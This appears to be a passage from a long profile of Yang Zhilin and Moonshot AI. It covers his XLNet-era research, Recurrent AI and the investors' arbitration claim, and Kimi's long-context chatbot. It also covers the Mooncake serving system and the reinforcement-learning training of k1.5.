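The small models give the cleanest comparison, because Liu and colleagues retrained BERT at that size with about the same text and number of steps as XLNet. On SQuAD 2.0, the original BERT scored 76.3, the retrained one 79.7 and XLNet about 81. On RACE, a set of questions from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, the scores in the same order were 64.3, 65.6 and 66.1 to 66.7. Better training therefore accounted for much, but not all, of XLNet's lead.

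Random ordering produced only part of the remaining improvement. Yang and colleagues trained a small Transformer-XL with BERT's masked-word method, and it scored 79.6 on SQuAD 2.0. About two thirds of the improvement over BERT on that test came without random ordering, but on RACE the share was less than half.

### What lasted

Other researchers continued to build on Transformer-XL for several years. *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) used it as a model's short-term memory, and *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) used it as the base for a model with an added store of facts. The 2021 paper pointed out that Transformer-XL extends the context only with text just before the current passage, so the researchers added a separate long-term memory that could search for material elsewhere.

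Later language models have adopted relative distance much more widely than Transformer-XL's exact formula. Many use rotary position embedding, a 2021 method that calculates attention from the distance between tokens in a different way. Carrying states from one segment to the next became less common in large models as developers trained them directly on much longer windows.

The field largely dropped XLNet's random ordering. By February 2024, Yang described next-token prediction on a growing scale as the foundation that all the leading developers shared. A chatbot has to write its answer from left to right, but it starts only after reading the whole question and any attached document. It can therefore use both "Thom Yorke" and "Radiohead" when it names the singer, without XLNet's special training.

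Yang's reputation as a researcher still rests largely on these two papers. In September 2026, Caixin Global counted more than 20 publications and over 52,000 citations to his name, up from the 22,000 citations Zhang reported in early 2024. He also published with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. When Zhang asked whether he had come up with the ideas first and then approached LeCun and Bengio, he answered, "Pretty much like that."

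### Yang's later view of this work

Yang told Zhang that he had learned the most at Google, where he freed himself from what he called "detailed woodcarving", inventing elaborate designs for small gains on small data sets. There he came to believe that researchers should not use a new algorithm for a problem they could solve with scale, and that an algorithm was most valuable when it made scaling work better. RoBERTa had made much the same case against XLNet, but Yang did not mention that dispute.

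He also criticized BERT in the interview that ChinaTalk translated, saying that people had stopped scaling it up because it lacked generality and that, however large it became, "it could never write an article". He didn't say whether he thought the same of XLNet, which he and his colleagues had tested on similar tasks.

Context length remained important to him. In the same interview he described the history of language models as a series of increases in how much text they could use, from about five words for the early method word2vec to several thousand for transformers and hundreds of thousands by 2024. He left out Transformer-XL, though it would fit easily into that history. Asked why Moonshot had made long context its first priority, he said that AI models would need large memories, just as computers had, and that a long record of conversations would let a model adapt to each user. He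 mentioned neither of his 2019 papers. Those interviews came before Kimi Delta Attention, a form of attention in K3 that needs less computation, so they offer no evidence that it grew out of his student work.

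## Recurrent AI, the founding of Moonshot in March 2023 and the investors' claim

Yang already had a company when he wrote the two papers. He had co-founded Recurrent AI in 2016, a year into his doctorate, and went home in 2019 to run it. Some of its investors later brought a legal claim against him over the way he left to start Moonshot.

### Recurrent AI

Yang's co-founders at Recurrent were Zhang Yutao and Chen Qicong. All three came from Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Laboratory, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration*. Caixin Global describes Chen as a Carnegie Mellon alumnus, and he may well have attended both universities. Tech Buzz China's profile *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026) says Zhang took his doctorate under Tang Jie, who had also taught Yang. Zhang was a core developer of AMiner, a search system for academic research.

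Recurrent sold businesses software for marketing, sales and customer service. It used Transformer-XL, Yang's method for carrying earlier text forward, which would have suited long conversations between salespeople and customers.

Most accounts date Recurrent AI to 2016, but *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) gives 2019, the year Yang finished his doctorate. DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？* supports the earlier date, reporting that a Chinese business database dates a Beijing company in the Recurrent group to 2016. 2019 may be the founding year of another company in the group.

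Recurrent raised $10 million in its Series A round. *Recurrent.ai announces Series A funding*, a notice from the company's law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, lists ZhenFund as the lead investor, joined by GSR Ventures, Eminence Ventures and WestSummit Capital. Caixin Global reports that Recurrent raised nearly $100 million in total and also lists Boyu Capital and HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) as investors. The Telegraph, as quoted in MoneyWeek, wrote that Recurrent taught Yang "how to woo investors and scale a business".

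### PanGu and Wu Dao

Yang also worked on much larger models than those in his student papers. Recurrent and Huawei Cloud, Huawei's cloud-computing arm, built PanGu, a Chinese-language model. Yang began working with Huawei in 2020, and PanGu came out in 2021, billed as the industry's first Chinese-language model with 100 billion parameters. Sun credits Yang with a critical role in PanGu's core technologies but doesn't specify which ones.

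In 2021 Yang also worked on Wu Dao, a series of large models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to some profiles, he led a team there, but Caixin Global reports only that he took part.

Profiles usually list the two projects as credentials without saying what he learned from them, but the size of the models gives some idea. PanGu had roughly 300 times as many parameters as XLNet. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, more than any single AI chip could hold at the time, and training needs several times as much memory again. Engineers therefore had to divide the model among many chips and have them exchange results without long waits. XLNet could fit on a single chip, and its developers used hundreds mainly to finish sooner.

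Wu Dao 2.0, which the academy announced in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters and was a mixture of experts, the design Moonshot later chose for K2 and K3. It is unclear whether Wu Dao influenced that choice, because many other developers were also using mixtures of experts by 2025. Yang credited Google with teaching him to rely on scale. The two Chinese projects probably taught him more about the engineering and money that scale required.

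### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about a month later Yang travelled to the United States to learn more about it. Caixin Global reports that he saw late 2022 as a historical turning point because three things had come together: high-quality data on the internet, mature computing infrastructure and an effective way of training transformers. Each depended on the others, because a larger model needs more text and more chips to process it, and the expense makes sense only if the model keeps improving as it grows.

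This argument explains why a company could build something like ChatGPT, but it doesn't fully explain the timing, because developers already had most of the same ingredients in 2021, when Recurrent was working on PanGu. ChatGPT provided new evidence of demand at the end of 2022. In an interview excerpted in Tech Buzz China's profile of him, Yang said AI companies had previously concentrated on selling to businesses, whereas ChatGPT reached people with no technical background. "Hitting 100 million users was a clear signal," he said.

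Recurrent sold to businesses. DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026) describes the corporate AI market of that period as dependent on particular uses, data from each industry and work delivered project by project. The same general model would serve everyone, but it would cost far more to train before it earned anything.

Yang later wrote that he and Recurrent's shareholders had disagreed. In December 2024, a person close to Moonshot told the newspaper Beijing Business Today that the shareholders then claiming part of the company had not thought much of its prospects at the start. Sina reposted the report in July 2026.

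### The name and the founders

Moonshot's Chinese name, Yue zhi Anmian, means "the dark side of the moon" and comes from the Pink Floyd album, Yang's favourite. Startmag reports that the founders wanted to celebrate the fiftieth anniversary of the record, which came out in March 1973. Yang has also explained the name by comparing artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work) to the moon, of which "you usually only see the illuminated side".

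The anniversary fits a founding date of March 2023, the month that both TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) and Sun give. Tech Buzz China and Sina's reprint of the Caixin profile give April. The founders may have started work in March and registered the company in April.

Many profiles name three founders: Yang, a language specialist, and Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, who both came from computer vision. Zhou, the guitarist in Yang's student band Splay, took charge of model training. He had worked at Megvii, a Beijing company known for face recognition, where he helped design ShuffleNet, an image-recognition network small enough to run on phones. Wu had worked at Facebook's AI laboratory and was one of the main developers of Detectron2, widely used software for finding objects in pictures.

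Caixin Global, TechNode, Pandaily and Tech Buzz China also count Zhang Yutao as a co-founder. They have good reason to, because he left Recurrent with Yang to create Moonshot and became its chief technology officer. The shorter list seems to come from retellings of the band story, which doesn't involve him.

That story is only partly true. Zhou was certainly in Splay. Some profiles put Wu in the band too, but Caixin Global, which gives the fullest account of Yang's university friendships, mentions only Zhou as a bandmate among the founders and describes Zhang Yutao as a classmate. Startmag's description of the founders as "Chinese researchers and amateur musicians" fits two or three of them.

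In December 2024 Yang named Zhang Yutong, now Moonshot's president, as another co-founder (not to be confused with Zhang Yutao, the technology chief). She was an investor at GSR Ventures, which had put money into Recurrent, and her shares in Moonshot became the most bitterly contested part of the investors' case.

### What Yang set out to build

Yang's stated goal from the start was artificial general intelligence, and he named three milestones toward it. The first was long context, which he regarded as a new form of computer memory.

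The second was a multimodal world model. A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text, and a world model predicts what will happen next in a situation, such as where a ball will land. People rarely write such things down in detail, so a model trained only on text may learn them poorly. Two of Moonshot's founders were computer-vision engineers, which gave the company some relevant experience, though its first product handled only text.

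The third was a general architecture that could keep improving as it grew, without human input. Developers of early chatbots paid people to write good answers and rank bad ones, so training was limited by how fast those people worked and what they knew. Reinforcement learning with automatic tests removes part of that limit, but people still choose the tasks and write most of the tests, so even Moonshot's later models fall short of what Yang described.

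These ambitions were not yet designs, and Yang expected them to take a long time to achieve. In March 2024 he said AI was about how to change the world over the next ten to twenty years, not about finding a product that people wanted in the next year or two. According to Startmag, he imagined Moonshot as a combination of OpenAI's technological idealism and the corporate philosophy of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance had grown by building apps for a mass audience, so the ByteDance half meant winning users quickly.

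### The claim over Recurrent

In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors began arbitration against Yang and Zhang Yutao at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre. In arbitration, private adjudicators make a binding decision in place of a court. The proceedings are normally confidential, so nearly all public information about the case comes from the two sides or from unnamed people close to them.

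Pandaily names the five as GSR Ventures, Eminence Ventures, Boyu Capital, WestSummit Capital and Zoo Capital, and lists Recurrent itself as a sixth claimant. TechNode and Beijing Business Today list the same five under their Chinese names. Caixin Global's summary includes 5Y Capital, and Sun includes Sequoia China, but both are probably mistakes. TechNode counts seven investors, which matches the five plus HongShan and ZhenFund, so those two appear not to have joined the claim. TechNode reports that several of Recurrent's backers had also invested in Moonshot, while others, including GSR, had not.

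The five investors alleged that Yang and Zhang Yutao had started raising money for Moonshot and set it up before obtaining waivers from them. Investors in a start-up often require its founders to work for it full time. Yang and Zhang Yutao had such an obligation to Recurrent, and needed it waived in writing before they could run another company.

Zhu Xiaohu, the managing partner of GSR Ventures, said publicly on 5 December 2024 that Moonshot had begun as a project inside Recurrent and had developed there for more than two years. That would mean it began around the time of PanGu, well before ChatGPT. He also said that Recurrent's board did not sign the resolution approving the separation until January 2024, after a delay of more than half a year. By then Moonshot had been operating for about ten months and had launched its chatbot.

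The two-year claim is hard to judge. Recurrent had worked on large language models, and Yang had gained experience there at its investors' expense, but Zhu's published remarks don't identify any program or model that Moonshot took over. Recurrent's lawyers did not make a more specific allegation of that kind until 2026.

### Yang's answer

Yang replied the next day in a long WeChat post. He wrote that in February 2023 he and Chen, Recurrent's chief executive, had agreed that Moonshot would be a separate company and that Recurrent would receive some of its shares for free. He said there was a written record of the discussions. Recurrent's stake came to 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares.

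He also wrote that every Recurrent director had signed the board resolution, including those appointed by outside investors. A contract between the two companies then settled the shareholding and their future cooperation, and released him and Zhang Yutao from their full-time obligations. He said he had completed every step that Recurrent's investment agreements required.

According to DoNews, Yang also said that he had given up half his shares in Recurrent without payment, and that he had helped Recurrent sell some of its Moonshot shares when the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 left Recurrent short of cash. If he did help with the sale, Recurrent benefited from the arrangement well before it objected. His claim to have given up shares is harder to reconcile with the public register, which still lists Yang, Zhang Yutao and Chen with 27.19% each of the Beijing company in the Recurrent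 group. He may have surrendered shares in Recurrent's holding company, which is a separate entity.

Much of what Zhu and Yang said is compatible. Yang could have made a deal with Chen in February 2023 and obtained the directors' signatures eleven months later. The dispute would then be about whether Chen's agreement was enough for Yang to start raising money, and whether a later board vote could make up for missing consent. An investor's representative may approve a plan as a director without giving up the investor's contractual rights as a shareholder. Only the agreements could settle this, and neither side has published them.

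### Zhang Yutong's shares

Zhu's main complaint was about his former partner Zhang Yutong, who had joined GSR in 2011, invested in Recurrent in 2016 and become a managing partner in 2020. According to TechNode, she later played a central part in bringing Alibaba into Moonshot's February 2024 funding round of more than $1 billion. She had left GSR by that April, and Moonshot told reporters at the time that she had not officially taken a position with the company.

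Zhu said that Zhang Yutong had received nine million Moonshot shares, 14% of the total, on the day the company began, and had concealed them when she signed the Recurrent board's resolution. He said GSR dismissed her for this. He accused her of breaching her fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put the interests of the people whose company or money she managed ahead of her own. By his figures, she received almost one and a half times as many shares as Recurrent did. If he is right, she helped decide how much of Moonshot her investors' company should get while she held a large personal stake in Moonshot.

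Yang defended the grant, writing that he had little experience of business, strategy or fundraising and had invited her to join as a co-founder because she was the most suitable person he knew. The person close to Moonshot said she had to earn the shares over four years by meeting performance goals, whereas Recurrent's shareholders could sell theirs at once.

That is a reasonable defence of the size of the grant, but it doesn't settle the question of disclosure. Someone who must wait four years for shares still has an interest in the company from the day they are promised. Zhu replied within half an hour that Yang had avoided all the key questions. Neither Yang nor Moonshot said when she had joined.

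Zhu's version has a weakness too. *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, dates Zhang Yutong's resignation as a Recurrent director to 2022. If so, she could not have voted as a director in January 2024, although she might have signed for GSR in some other capacity. She would still have owed duties to GSR and its investors, so the accusation doesn't depend entirely on her board seat. She did not respond to Reuters or to Sun.

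Zhu told Beijing Business Today that he mainly wanted a public apology from her and did not care about the shares. He was willing to drop the claims against Yang and the rest of the team. But he spoke for only one of the five investors, and the later negotiations were about equity.

### From arbitration to settlement talks

TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025) reported that both sides had paid the arbitration centre's fees by late February 2025 and that the tribunal was in place. Yang had offered to give up some of his shares, but fewer than the investors wanted.

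On 11 March 2026 Recurrent's lawyers made broader accusations in a letter to Moonshot's investors. They alleged that Yang and Zhang Yutao had made false statements to Recurrent's investors and enriched themselves at its expense. They also alleged that in April 2023 someone had moved servers holding vital language-model data from Recurrent to a Moonshot subsidiary without permission, and that in September 2024 Zhang Yutao had other important data deleted. The lawyers gave no evidence for the claims about data, and Reuters, which saw the letter, could not establish whether its contents were accurate. Recurrent and its investors were also considering a separate action against Zhang Yutong in the Cayman Islands.

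Yang and Zhang Yutao did not answer Reuters' questions about the letter. Before the letter, in 2024, Yang had denied wrongdoing, and in November of that year their lawyer, David Morrison, had said the case had no legal or factual basis. The allegation about the servers would be the most serious for Moonshot if Recurrent could prove it, because it concerns the origins of the company's technology as well as the division of its shares.

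Recurrent and its investors want compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. A person with knowledge of the dispute told Reuters that this could be worth more than $700 million at Moonshot's June 2026 valuation of $30 billion. That is about 2.3% of the company rather than 10.5%, because Moonshot has issued many new shares since its founding. The same stake would be worth nearly $1.2 billion at the $50 billion valuation Moonshot reached later in the year.

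Published accounts conflict on whether the two sides have settled. In July 2026 the Telegraph reported that they had, and MoneyWeek repeated it. In September Caixin Global reported that negotiations over equity were continuing. A Reuters story of 12 October, carried by AsiaOne, supports Caixin. It reported that the case was still in arbitration, that the executives were holding settlement talks, and that people familiar with the dispute did not know whether an agreement was close. The Telegraph was therefore almost certainly wrong, perhaps because it mistook an offer or the talks for a deal.

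One of Reuters' sources did not expect the dispute to stop Moonshot's listing but said it could complicate the process, since buyers of the shares would want to know who owned what. Yang and Zhang Yutao were still directors of Recurrent's holding company.

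## The Kimi chatbot and long context, 2023 to 2024

Moonshot's first product was the Kimi chatbot, which entered closed testing in October 2023 and opened to the public on 16 November. Its selling point was the amount of text it accepted at once, up to 200,000 Chinese characters, or roughly a full-length novel. Yang, who had worked on long context with Transformer-XL, chose to specialise in it in February or March 2023, while setting up the company.

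### Why Yang called it memory

A language model's parameters stay the same while people use it, so anything it needs to know about a particular user or document has to fit in the context window. A computer similarly loads a file into memory before a program can edit it. Yang expected windows to grow by several orders of magnitude. He said in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin* that with a billion tokens, "today's problems will cease to be problems".

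Yang was thinking mainly of personalisation. In early 2024 ChatGPT gave much the same answer to the same prompt from one day to the next. Companies that wanted a model to suit their own users often fine-tuned it, training it further on extra examples. Yang expected long records of conversations to make fine-tuning unnecessary. Instructions could also grow, from ten words to 10,000 or a million.

This works only if the model uses everything in the context window well and the company can afford to process it. The character counts that Moonshot advertised don't show whether either condition is met.

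### What people did with it

Some users uploaded 50 CVs and asked Kimi to pick the best candidates. Yang said Moonshot had not thought to test this before the launch. Others used Kimi to read long documents in English. Moonshot also ran a service that answered questions about research papers.

Moonshot later published the lengths and timings of an hour of Kimi conversations, without the text. The average request contained about 12,000 tokens and the average answer 343, so people were using Kimi far more for reading than for writing. The request average overstates how much people typed or uploaded, because each request also includes the earlier turns of the conversation. The longest requests reached about 128,000 tokens, roughly the full 200,000 characters. An hour is a small sample, but it suggests that most users needed a fairly long window and only a few needed a very long one.

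### How well Kimi used long texts

Moonshot described its long context as "lossless", by which Yang meant that Kimi could recover specific details from a long text and reason about them. AI Technology Review's *The Rise of Moonshot from the Perspective of China's LLMs* explains that this is difficult because models tend to concentrate on the beginning and end of a long text and neglect the middle. For example, a model choosing candidates from 50 CVs could overlook the 27th and still produce a shortlist that sounds confident.

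Researchers often test a model's retrieval by hiding an unrelated fact at different places in a long document and asking the model for it. Choosing among 50 applicants also requires comparing them, which is harder to do and to test.

Yang made a similar distinction. He said a window of millions or billions of tokens meant little on its own, and that reasoning, faithfulness to the text and the ability to follow instructions within that window also mattered. But he compared Kimi with its competitors in general terms, saying that Claude and GPT-4 "might not do as well" with English documents. When Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News remarked that Moonshot didn't seem to publish scores as its competitors did, Yang answered that many benchmarks had problems and that users were the best judges. Users can judge whether an answer is helpful, but they are much worse at noticing what a model has missed in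 a document they haven't read, and they usually give Kimi a document because they haven't read it.

### Two million characters and a two-day outage

On 18 March 2024 Moonshot announced a version of Kimi that accepted two million characters, ten times as many as five months earlier. Xu Xinran, its vice-president of engineering, said it would help with analysing entire codebases, completing multi-step tasks and building assistants that remembered important information, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPOST. The version had only just entered testing, so these were still hopes. Two million characters is about 1.3 million tokens, using the ratio of characters to tokens for Kimi's first window. Google had announced a model with a million-token window a month before, so Moonshot was among the leaders in context length.

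The announcement attracted more users than Moonshot's computers could serve, and Kimi went down on 21 March for two days. Moonshot apologised. Liu (2026), an independent writer who spent 100 hours inside the company for the Chinese magazine Renwu, recalls that stock-market investors began to talk about "Kimi concept stocks", shares in listed companies loosely connected to the chatbot.

By May, Moonshot was selling priority access at six prices, from 5.2 yuan (about $0.70) for four days to 399 yuan (about $55) for a year. Free users still competed for the remaining capacity.

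### What a long conversation costs

Long conversations are expensive because of the key-value cache, the stored results that spare a model from recomputing earlier tokens. Moonshot did not publish the design of Kimi's own model. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mooncake*, a paper by Moonshot engineers and Tsinghua researchers, used the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in its place. The size of the cache in bytes is

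$$n \times l \times \frac{2d}{g} \times s$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $l$ the number of layers and $d$ the length of the list of numbers that represents a token in each layer. The 2 is there because the model stores two lists, the keys and the values. Groups of $g$ attention heads, the parts of a layer that do the weighing, share the same stored lists, and $s$ is the number of bytes per number. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers, groups of eight and two bytes per number, which gives 320 kilobytes per token.

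A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 40 gigabytes, half the memory of an Nvidia A800, one of the chips Moonshot used to run Kimi. At two million characters, one user's cache would take up about 410 gigabytes, more than five A800s can hold. A thousand ordinary conversations of 12,000 tokens each would together need almost 4 terabytes, the entire memory of about 50 A800s, not including the memory needed for the model itself.

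The model also has to process the text before it can start to answer. Qin and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

$$l \times \left(4n^2d + 22nd^2\right)$$

The first term comes from attention and grows with the square of the text's length, while the second grows linearly. Lengthening the text 16-fold, from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, therefore multiplies the computation by about 53. Even at its theoretical top speed, a server with eight A800s would take 24 seconds to process the longer text.

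### How Mooncake divides the work

Moonshot runs Kimi on a system called Mooncake, which uses separate machines to process the prompt and generate the answer. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) first described the system in *Mooncake* in June 2024, three months after the outage.

Reading, which engineers call prefill, processes many tokens at once and keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. Writing, or decoding, produces one token at a time for each user and depends more on memory, so a chip works efficiently only if it writes many answers together. When the same machine does both, reading a newly uploaded book can interrupt the answers the machine is writing for other users.

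In Mooncake, a scheduler assigns each request to one reading machine and one writing machine. The reading machine processes the prompt layer by layer and sends each layer's part of the cache to the writing machine as soon as it is ready, so the transfer overlaps with the calculation. For very long prompts, several reading machines work like an assembly line, each handling a share of the layers. The first machine processes the first chunk of text and passes the results to the second machine, then starts on the next chunk while the second machine continues with the first.

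Other researchers had already proposed this separation. Qin and colleagues say that Splitwise, a 2023 system, encouraged their work, and that Mooncake also drew on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Mooncake is more distinctive in how it handles the cache afterwards.

### A shared store of earlier work

AI servers contain ordinary memory and solid-state drives that are mostly idle. Mooncake combines these across many servers into a single store for key-value caches. If a new request begins with text that Kimi has already processed, the machine reading it can load the stored results and compute only the rest.

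The match has to start at the first token because the results for each token depend on everything before it. Mooncake divides the text into blocks and gives each block a code calculated from its contents and those of all preceding blocks. In one example from the published traffic, a request of 6,955 tokens was followed about three seconds later by one of 6,472. Their first 12 blocks of 512 tokens were identical, so only the last 328 tokens of the second request had to be computed.

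Some repetition comes from the standard instructions developers put at the start of every request. Follow-up questions also repeat the whole conversation so far. About 40% of the input in Kimi's conversations was reusable. The share could reach 90% for questions about research papers, where many readers ask about the same document.

Fetching the results is worthwhile only if it takes less time than computing them again. Mooncake moved a 40-gigabyte cache between servers in under half a second, at 87 gigabytes a second. Recomputing it would have taken at least 24 seconds. Sharing also matters because one server's memory is too small. A terabyte holds about 3 million tokens, which allowed less than half the possible reuse in most of the tests. Nearly all the possible reuse required space for 50 million tokens, or the pooled memory of at least 20 servers.

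The machine that holds the right cache may be busy, so the scheduler estimates the waiting, transfer and reading times for each machine and chooses the one with the lowest total. In a test on 16 servers, the average wait for the first token was 19.7 seconds when the scheduler chose machines at random, 5.3 seconds when it chose the least busy one, and 3.1 seconds with Mooncake's method.

### Turning users away early

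AI chips were scarce, so Moonshot could not simply add servers at busy times, and Mooncake had to reject some requests. Rejecting a request is most wasteful after the system has read a long prompt, because that computation is lost. Mooncake therefore checks whether both the machines that read prompts and those that write replies have room before it accepts a request.

The first version of this rule made the machines' workload swing up and down. When the writing machines had little to do, the scheduler accepted many requests. By the time the reading machines had processed them, the writing machines were full, so the scheduler rejected new requests and the reading machines fell idle. Once the writing machines emptied, the cycle began again. Qin and colleagues reduced these swings by predicting how busy the writing machines would be when each prompt had been processed. They assumed that every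 answer took the same time to write, because answer lengths were hard to know in advance.

In a test of the rules that replayed 23,000 real requests at twice the original speed, the system rejected 4,183 requests without early rejection, 3,771 with early rejection, and 3,589 with early rejection based on prediction. Adding prediction-based early rejection therefore cut rejections by 14%, but the system still rejected about 16% of all requests.

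### How large the gains were

The two papers report very different gains, depending on the requests and on how quickly the system had to answer.

| Test | Requests | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, artificial requests | 16,000 to 128,000 tokens each | 50% to 525% |
| 2024 paper, public data sets | Summaries and questions on long documents | 20% and 40% |
| 2024 paper, replayed Kimi traffic | About 8,000 tokens on average | About 75% |
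| 2025 paper, replayed Kimi conversations | About 12,000 tokens on average | 59% to 498% |
| 2025 paper, replayed agent and tool traffic | About 8,600 tokens on average | 22% to 64% |
| 2025 paper, live Kimi service | All traffic | 107% on H800 chips, 115% on A800s |

Mooncake's largest gains over vLLM come under the most demanding conditions. The 498% gain applies when tokens must arrive no more than 0.1 seconds apart, a limit Mooncake met for about six times as many requests as vLLM. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, the gain falls to 59%. The 75% gain in the 2024 paper also counts only requests served fast enough. Nearly all of Mooncake's requests met the limit, compared with 57% of vLLM's.

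The version of vLLM in the 2025 tests could reuse repeated text or split long prompts into chunks, but Qin and colleagues could not test the two features together. Combining them might have narrowed the gap with Mooncake. The live figures avoid that problem because they compare Mooncake with the system Moonshot had used before, though they come from the company's own records. Other engineers can repeat the replayed tests because Moonshot published the traffic data. Those tests used a stand-in model and measured only speed and capacity, and neither they nor the live figures measure the quality of Kimi's answers.

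By the time of Qin and colleagues' 2025 paper, Mooncake was running on thousands of servers and processing more than 100 billion tokens a day. The paper won a best paper award in February 2025 at FAST, a data storage conference run by the computing association USENIX.

### Advertising and the fall in rank

Moonshot also advertised to attract more users, with a budget that Liu puts at tens of millions of yuan a month. Even the low end of that range, 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), is more than the $2.4 million that an investor quoted by the Financial Times said Moonshot earned in all of 2024. In June 2024 an insider told reporters that the company was developing a role-playing app and a music-video generator for the American market, but Moonshot denied any plans to release products overseas.

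Liu describes a marketing meeting on 24 December 2024 that lasted until about four in the morning. A 26-year-old employee with no previous experience in the industry cried in front of more than 30 colleagues because the founders wanted more changes to a Lunar New Year campaign she had already revised six times. Liu wrote this more than a year later, when Moonshot had recovered and employees could describe the episode as something the company had outgrown. Still, Moonshot let Liu publish without review, and the scene is unflattering to its founders.

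The tracking site aicpb ranked Kimi third by monthly active users in August, and Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users for November. By June 2025 Kimi had dropped to seventh. The Financial Times, quoted in MoneyWeek, described it as an instant hit that was "plagued by outages" and overtaken by larger rivals.

Kimi may well have kept most of its audience and fallen in rank because competitors grew faster. The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) cites aicpb's figure of 50 million users worldwide in August 2025, across the web and phone versions. That figure isn't directly comparable with Moonshot's 36 million, because aicpb and Moonshot may have counted users differently, and the release of K2 in July may have attracted new users.

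### What long context and advertising achieved

Long context brought people to Kimi. The rush of users in March 2024 came within days of the two-million-character announcement, and Caixin Global credits the longer context window with making the chatbot mainstream. Tony Peng, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, told The Wire China that Moonshot was "one of the hottest rockstars of 2024".

Long context probably also helped Moonshot attract investors. Many of them told AI Technology Review that long context and a focus on consumers set the company apart from other Chinese start-ups. Alibaba led the February 2024 funding round a month before Moonshot announced the two-million-character window, so investors in that round were responding to the original window, Yang's reputation and the general enthusiasm for AI.

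Keeping users was harder, because a long context window gives people a reason to try a chatbot but little reason to stay once other chatbots can read the same documents. A company like ByteDance could also promote a chatbot in apps that hundreds of millions of people already used, while Moonshot had to buy advertising. Spending tens of millions of yuan a month on it made sense only if users were worth much more to Moonshot than they paid.

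Yang argued in February 2024 that user data would eventually improve AI more than larger models would, and that a company that cared too little about users might never reach artificial general intelligence. But he acknowledged in the same interview that, for text, larger models still helped far more, and that each new generation made most of the previous one's user data useless. On that reasoning, Moonshot was paying to attract users before their data could help it much.

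Heavy traffic during this period, including the March rush, led Moonshot to build Mooncake, which it might not otherwise have built so soon. The company also used Mooncake's transfer software to move copies of its models between machines.

According to the Financial Times profile that Acento carried, Yang concluded after DeepSeek released R1 that Moonshot had turned to commerce too early, and he stopped marketing the chatbot.

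## The change of course after DeepSeek R1 and the making of Kimi K2

On 20 January 2025 Moonshot announced k1.5, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. Both companies reported scores similar to those of o1, which OpenAI had launched the previous year. A week later R1 was famous around the world, but few people outside China had heard of k1.5.

### How k1.5 learned to reason

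Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe how Moonshot trained the model with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a computer could check. The training program adjusted the model to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is one of $K$ attempts at problem $x$, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The fraction compares the attempt's probability now with its probability when the model wrote it. Suppose one attempt in four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, so the average is 0.25. If $\beta$ is 1, the expression is smallest when the correct attempt is about 2.1 times as probable as before and each wrong one is about 0.78 times as probable. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its previous state.

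Moonshot left out two common components of such systems. One was a value function, a second network that estimates after each step how likely the attempt is to succeed. It would give a wrong step a low score even if the model later noticed the mistake and recovered. Du and colleagues wanted the model to learn to recover, so they rewarded the final answer and did not penalize false starts.

The other was tree search, in which a separate program explores several continuations and returns to the most promising, much as a chess program does. Du and colleagues argued that a model with a long context window could do this in the text it generates, by trying an approach, judging it and going back to an earlier idea. This gave long context, which already interested Yang, a new use, and k1.5 was trained on up to 128,000 tokens at a time.

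Long reasoning takes a lot of computation, so Moonshot added a reward for brevity. A correct answer gained up to 0.5 if it was short compared with other attempts at the same problem, or lost up to 0.5 if it was long. A wrong answer could lose points for length but never gain them for brevity. The system also paused attempts that ran past a limit and resumed them in the next round, so that a few very long ones didn't hold up the rest.

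On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, k1.5 scored 77.5, compared with 74.4 for o1 and 79.8 for R1. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 62.5, below o1's 67.2.

### Why R1 took the attention

These scores don't explain the difference in fame. R1 was slightly better at mathematics, but only k1.5 could reason about images. The companies differed much more in what they let people do with their models. DeepSeek put R1's weights online under the permissive MIT licence, so outside researchers could run it straight away. It also offered the model free in its app and charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Moonshot published a paper about k1.5 but did not release the weights, and introduced the model gradually in its own products.

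DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, also described R1-Zero, a version that learned to check its own working through reinforcement learning alone, without first training on examples of good reasoning. Like Moonshot, DeepSeek did not use a value function, and it had tried tree search without success, so the two companies had separately arrived at much the same method.

By 27 January DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value that day. DeepSeek had reached the top with hardly any advertising, while Moonshot had been promoting Kimi heavily.

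### What Yang gave up

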